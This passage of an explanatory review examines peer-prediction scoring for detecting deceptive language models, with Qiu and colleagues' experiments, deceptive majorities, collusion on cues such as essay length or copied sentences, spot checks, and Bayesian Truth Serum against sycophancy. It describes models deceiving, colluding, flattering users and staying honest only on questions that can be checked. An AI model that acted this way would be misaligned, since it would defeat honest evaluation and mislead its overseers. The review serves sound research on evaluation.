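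On this account, a strong expert should bring the correlation between scores and correctness close to zero, which doesn't explain why the 7B expert's correlation was negative. The uneven yes-or-no example suggests a possible reason. Suppose that 90% of participants believe "yes" and that "yes" is correct. The expert already predicts "yes", so an honest "yes" scores only 0.007 on average, while an honest but mistaken "no" scores 0.31. An expert that predicts the right answer in advance may thus reward informative mistakes, while one that can't predict the answer mostly rewards agreement.

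Another explanation is how the experts were trained. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post by Qiu from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows program, examines a related measure of how well a judge model can predict a model's answer from its answers to other questions. Qiu compared the results with ratings from LMArena, where people vote on models' answers. Larger judges matched the ratings better if they had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text, but worse if they had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests and please users. The post suggests that instruction tuning targets preference rather than truth, so larger instruction-tuned models use their extra capacity partly for distractions such as style.

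The juror explanation depends only on the difference in ability, so it predicts that larger experts do worse however they were trained. If the direction of this effect depends on instruction tuning, the size gap can't be the whole cause. The peer-prediction experiments can't show whether it does, because they used instruction-tuned models. The post can't either, because it measures a model's consistency with itself and compares that with popularity, not honesty. Repeating the detection tests with pretrained versions of the same experts would be a direct and fairly easy way to check.

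The post also reports a failed experiment more closely related to peer prediction, in which Qiu scored a response by how much it improved a predictor model's forecasts of outside information, such as web search results. Different predictors agreed little about which responses were useful, and the scores did not correlate with LMArena ratings. The suspected cause was spurious correlation between tokens, which can make a text more probable just because it shares words with the response.

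Shared wording could inflate peer-prediction scores in the same way, although the method's successes show that the scores aren't pure noise when the target is another answer to the same question. Paraphrasing each source's answer before scoring it would show how much of the signal comes from shared wording.

### Cost and tests on newer models

Qiu and colleagues estimate that scoring about 37,000 questions with two 8B participants and a 7B expert takes 20 to 80 hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip. A 7B judge needs 10 to 30 hours to mark one 8B model, so the computing time per participant is similar. Peer prediction takes more computing as the group grows, because 2 participants require 2 rounds per question and 16 require 240. Using a very small expert offsets some of the increase.

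The models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a replication with newer ones. Robertson and Koyejo (2025) tested a related idea by asking a model how the information in different answers was related instead of how good the answers were. Under deliberate attack, this approach ranked a better item above a worse one 70% to 77% of the time, while other approaches could fall towards the 50% expected by chance. But they measured the relationship with total variation distance, which compares probabilities directly, because mutual information can be exponentially hard to estimate in the worst case. Their result therefore supports asking about relationships more than it supports the logarithmic score.

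Stanford AI Lab reports, in a post about a paper presented at ICML 2026, that language models are better at predicting what other models will say than what is true. This supports the premise that prediction is easier for a weak model than grading, although the lab adds that models tend to be wrong together.

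## When most models deceive or share the same error

Theorem 1 covers one liar among honest models, and three of the four participants in the retraining experiment were honest. But developers can't count on an honest majority. Models with similar training may deceive in similar ways, and models that learned from the same text may learn the same falsehoods.

### Deceptive majorities

The yes-or-no example shows how much the scores can depend on numbers. Suppose there are four participants, the liars always report the opposite of what they believe, and the expert takes every answer at face value. Two liars then help the expert predict each other as well as two honest models do, so the scores favour the larger camp:

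| Liars among the four | Honest model's score | Liar's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.64 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 3 | −0.64 | −0.08 |

Qiu and colleagues tested the same mixtures with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, giving the deceptive prompt to one, two or three of them. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored above them. That is slightly worse than in the table, where two against two is a tie. The experiment that ranked the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama also used Mistral-7B as its only expert, so its ranking would mean little if most of those models had been deceptive.

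SmolLM-360M, a much smaller expert, favoured honesty more often, but the result depends on the comparison. An evaluator needs to know whether honest copies outscore deceptive ones in the same run, while training depends on whether a particular model would score higher by being honest if the other models' answers stayed the same. In the two-against-two case above, all four models score −0.36, but any one of them would get −0.08 by switching sides, because two of its three peers are on the other side.

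With the 360M expert, a participant generally scored higher by being honest in all three mixtures when the other participants' answers stayed the same. Honest copies also outscored deceptive ones in the same run when one or two copies were deceptive. With three deceptive copies, the fitted curves gave conflicting results about which group scored higher. Qiu and colleagues write that this expert still detects deception by a majority, but the same-run comparison doesn't clearly support that.

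In the yes-or-no example, all the liars tell the same lie, so it can't explain how honesty ever wins against a majority. Models answering an open question may each invent a different lie. The deceptive copies had the same prompt but no plan for what to say, so these runs don't show what would happen if they agreed on one false answer. The runs also don't show that size explains the difference between the experts, since SmolLM and Mistral come from different developers and were trained differently. A better test would use experts of several sizes from one model family and tell the deceptive copies which falsehood to defend.

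### Collusion and spot checks

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion, which they call a challenging problem. They hope for guarantees like those for computer networks that keep working when some machines send false messages. In their slides, they suggest making collusion harder with a large and varied group that includes people as well as models, though they aren't satisfied with this remedy. It depends on the new members being independent, because adding ten more models with the same training could just enlarge the colluding group.

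An older result suggests that a better scoring rule wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider students who grade each other's essays. A student can judge an essay by reading it carefully, which takes effort, or by glancing at its length and formatting, which takes almost none. Every grader sees the same length, so graders can easily coordinate on it.

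Suppose careful readers agree on whether an essay is good 80% of the time, as in the yes-or-no example, and so score 0.19 each. If they instead call every long essay good and every short one bad, and half the essays are long, they always agree, and an expert that knows about this habit gives each of them a score of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. By Theorem 1, no equilibrium gives participants a higher score than honesty, but the theorem assumes that each participant has only one piece of private information, its personal answer. Here the readers have two, their opinion of the essay and its length, and they score higher by reporting length, even though it is useless for judging quality.

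Gao and colleagues prove that this can happen under any scoring rule that uses only the reports and doesn't require knowing the probabilities in advance. Such a rule can't distinguish reports based on careful reading from other reports. If one kind of information earns a higher score than another, then in some possible setting the higher-scoring kind is the one that takes less effort to get. If both earn the same score, graders still do better by skipping the careful reading.

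A fixed language model used as the expert is not quite such a rule, because it uses outside knowledge and may not recognise an arbitrary convention. But the proof of Theorem 1 assumes experts that make the best possible forecasts, and those experts would learn the convention. Language models can also coordinate on easily available information, such as the user's stated opinion or which multiple-choice option is longest.

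Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks. A trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, marks a random sample of the essays, and students earn points for agreeing with those marks. For the remaining essays, the teacher can either use peer prediction or give every student the same flat payment. One might expect peer prediction to reduce the number of checks needed. Under fairly natural assumptions, Gao and colleagues proved that the flat payment never needs more checks than any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined. It also makes honesty the best choice whatever the other students do. With the flat payment, a student is indifferent between reading and glancing when the chance of a check is

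p = c / (Y_read − Y_glance)

Here c is the effort of reading carefully, measured in points, and the two Y terms are the average points a student earns for reading and for glancing when a check happens. If reading takes 1 point of effort and earns 10 more points than glancing in a check, checking slightly over 10% of essays is enough. Peer prediction can raise this percentage because it rewards a student for glancing when all the other students glance, and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

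For language models, spot checks would mean mixing in questions with known answers. This works only if the models can't tell which questions the developers can check. If answer keys exist only for easy questions, a capable model could be honest on those and deceptive on the hard ones. The keys also have to be right. A spot check against the 1982 SAT key would have penalised the correct answer to the circle puzzle. The theorem concerns incentives for effort and honesty, so it doesn't show that peer prediction is useless for comparing models that have already finished training.

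### Errors that models share without colluding

Honest models that share an error can produce the same result as a colluding majority. Suppose three participants mistakenly answer that the small circle turns 3 times and one correctly answers 4. If an expert assigns equal probability to both answers and an 80% chance that participants agree, the three mistaken participants score 0.01 each and the correct one scores −0.92.

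An expert could avoid this by learning that a participant who answers 4 probably has peers who answer 3, but it is unlikely to learn that from three unrelated earlier questions.

In tests by Qiu and colleagues, how closely the scores tracked accuracy varied greatly by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. It was 0.66 across science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and 0.33 across all other subjects.

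Qiu and colleagues describe the last two figures as covering 123 and 132 domains, although their dataset has only 85. Those numbers add up to 255, or three times 85, so each data point is probably one of the three Llama models tested on one domain. That would make 41 STEM domains and 44 others. The figure for general knowledge may therefore rest on very few domains. The correlations also mix differences between subjects with differences between models, and a developer choosing a model needs to know only about the differences between models. A more relevant result for that developer is that, for every pair of models, a larger lead in score tended to go with a larger lead in accuracy.

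The scores also detected deception better in STEM subjects. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models disagree less about the probabilities there, so Theorem 2 would require a smaller group. Another possible reason is that models share fewer errors in STEM, since a calculation can go wrong in many ways, whereas models that learned from the same web pages may repeat the same misconception about history. Counting how often wrong answers coincide in each subject would help test this.

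Related methods have had trouble with shared beliefs too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting accurate answers from a model without labels for the task. They used prompts and probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity), but not peer prediction. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The researchers had added an irrelevant cue to one of the solutions at random. When the cue was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the cue was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense.

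In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, though the two were unrelated in the data. The exceptions combined many probes identified by principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary. Peer prediction could have the same weakness, because if all the participants lean the same way, one slanted answer helps the expert predict another. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed because people use these methods where they have no labels.

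*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the peer-prediction paper, responds to a general form of this objection. It studies methods that answer many questions together by searching for the combination of answers to which a pretrained model assigns the highest probability. A critic might worry that such a search would settle on a self-consistent conspiracy theory. The paper argues that pretraining already makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, because they contradict so much of the training text, but it leaves open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

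The paper also describes an experiment in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored GPT-5's solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems. Deceptive solutions seemed more probable than honest ones when scored individually, but honest solutions helped more in predicting one another. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues explain that a deceptive solution fits poorly with related material because it must avoid true statements that would expose it.

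A sincere misconception doesn't have to avoid anything, and a common one appears often in the training text. Canavan and colleagues tested methods that also used pretrained models, and those methods still followed political leaning. The reply is therefore more convincing for unusual falsehoods than for popular ones.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Comparing an answer's popularity with what the group expected can make the majority less powerful. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) did this with Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, to reduce models' habit of changing an answer to suit the user. They showed a model a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, then sampled 64 responses. Each response gave an answer and a prediction of how many would answer "true". Training then favoured the responses with the highest rewards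 in the group.

An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, and a separate term rewards accurate predictions. If 40% of responses are "true" and every prediction was 30%, "true" scores ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 and "false" scores ln(0.6/0.7) = −0.15, so the minority answer scores higher.

Before this training, the user's opinion changed the answers of the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3-3B on 23% of test questions. Afterwards, it changed them on 4%, and the model's accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But this result comes from one training run and only 100 test questions, and three of the four other models changed little on this test. The training also used about 80 times as much computing as a method with labelled examples, which reduced the rate of changed answers to 1%.

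Mytsyk and colleagues also tried parts of the reward separately, as well as other rewards. The table shows how each changed the share of answers that flipped, in percentage points, under an ordinary prompt and under one that also asked for a prediction:

| Reward | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19.0 | −18.5 |
| Surprise term only | +24.5 | −24.0 |
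| Prediction term only | −13.6 | −20.9 |
| Known correct answers | −18.0 | −21.9 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | −24.0 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | +0.5 |
| Randomized Robust version | +0.2 | −3.6 |

Peer Truth Serum rewards a response for matching another, and rewards it more if the answer was rare in the past. The two Robust versions also reward agreement, but give no extra reward for rarity. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers is what reduces sycophancy. The results from training on each term alone fit this conjecture poorly. The prediction term doesn't depend on the answer, yet it worked nearly as well alone as the full reward, and the researchers can't explain why. With the surprise term alone, the model learned to give the same answer to everything, so the apparent improvement of 24.0 points is an artefact.

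The Bayesian Truth Serum has a theoretical advantage against a dishonest majority. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in very large groups, honest answers receive higher rewards on average than answers that copy the user, even if most of the group copies. The proof assumes that the group's predictions account for the copying, so the user's opinion is no more common than predicted. Until the predictions adjust, copying can be rewarded more than honesty. If all 64 responses agree with the user and confidently predict this agreement, every reward is zero and training doesn't push the model back towards honesty.

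In Mytsyk and colleagues' method, all 64 responses come from one model, so they share its misconceptions, and the researchers note that their reward would preserve a wrong belief. They tested the reward only on questions with a fixed choice of answers, whereas Qiu and colleagues' method can score a page of reasoning.

### Limiting the effect of extreme scores

Logarithmic scores have no lower limit, so one bad forecast can outweigh many good ones. If a source's answer lowers the probability of the target's answer from 0.5 to 0.001, the source loses 6.2 points, as much as it would gain from 13 agreements in the yes-or-no example. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) uses a bounded measure instead. It shows a language model two responses and asks whether both are about the same material, such as a document to be summarised. The score is the share of matching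 pairs that the model recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus 1. Shares of 80% and 70% give 0.5, and every score lies between −1 and 1.

Their main theorem concerns how much shared information anyone can certify from N pairs of responses without assuming anything about how the responses are distributed. The limits are

mutual information: ln(2kN²)

bounded measure: 1 − 1/(2kN²)

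where a larger k makes the limit looser but more certain to hold. With k = 20, ten pairs can certify at most 8.3 units of mutual information, and a thousand pairs at most 17.5. Certifying 100 units, which two long answers might well share, would take nearly 10²¹ pairs. For the bounded measure, the limit is already above 0.999 with ten pairs.

These are worst-case limits, so they don't show that logarithmic scores usually fail. An expert language model also starts with considerable knowledge of how answers are distributed. Robertson and Koyejo measured 70% to 77% under attack, an advantage over direct grading by LLM judges, which scored only 54% to 67%.

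The bounded measure doesn't prevent collusion. Its guarantee covers participants that distort their information separately, and Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that it can fail if participants add shared but unhelpful material. Two models could agree to copy the first sentence of every document, which would make their responses easy to match without making either more accurate. If both misread a document in the same way, their responses would also be easier to match, even though neither was trying to deceive.
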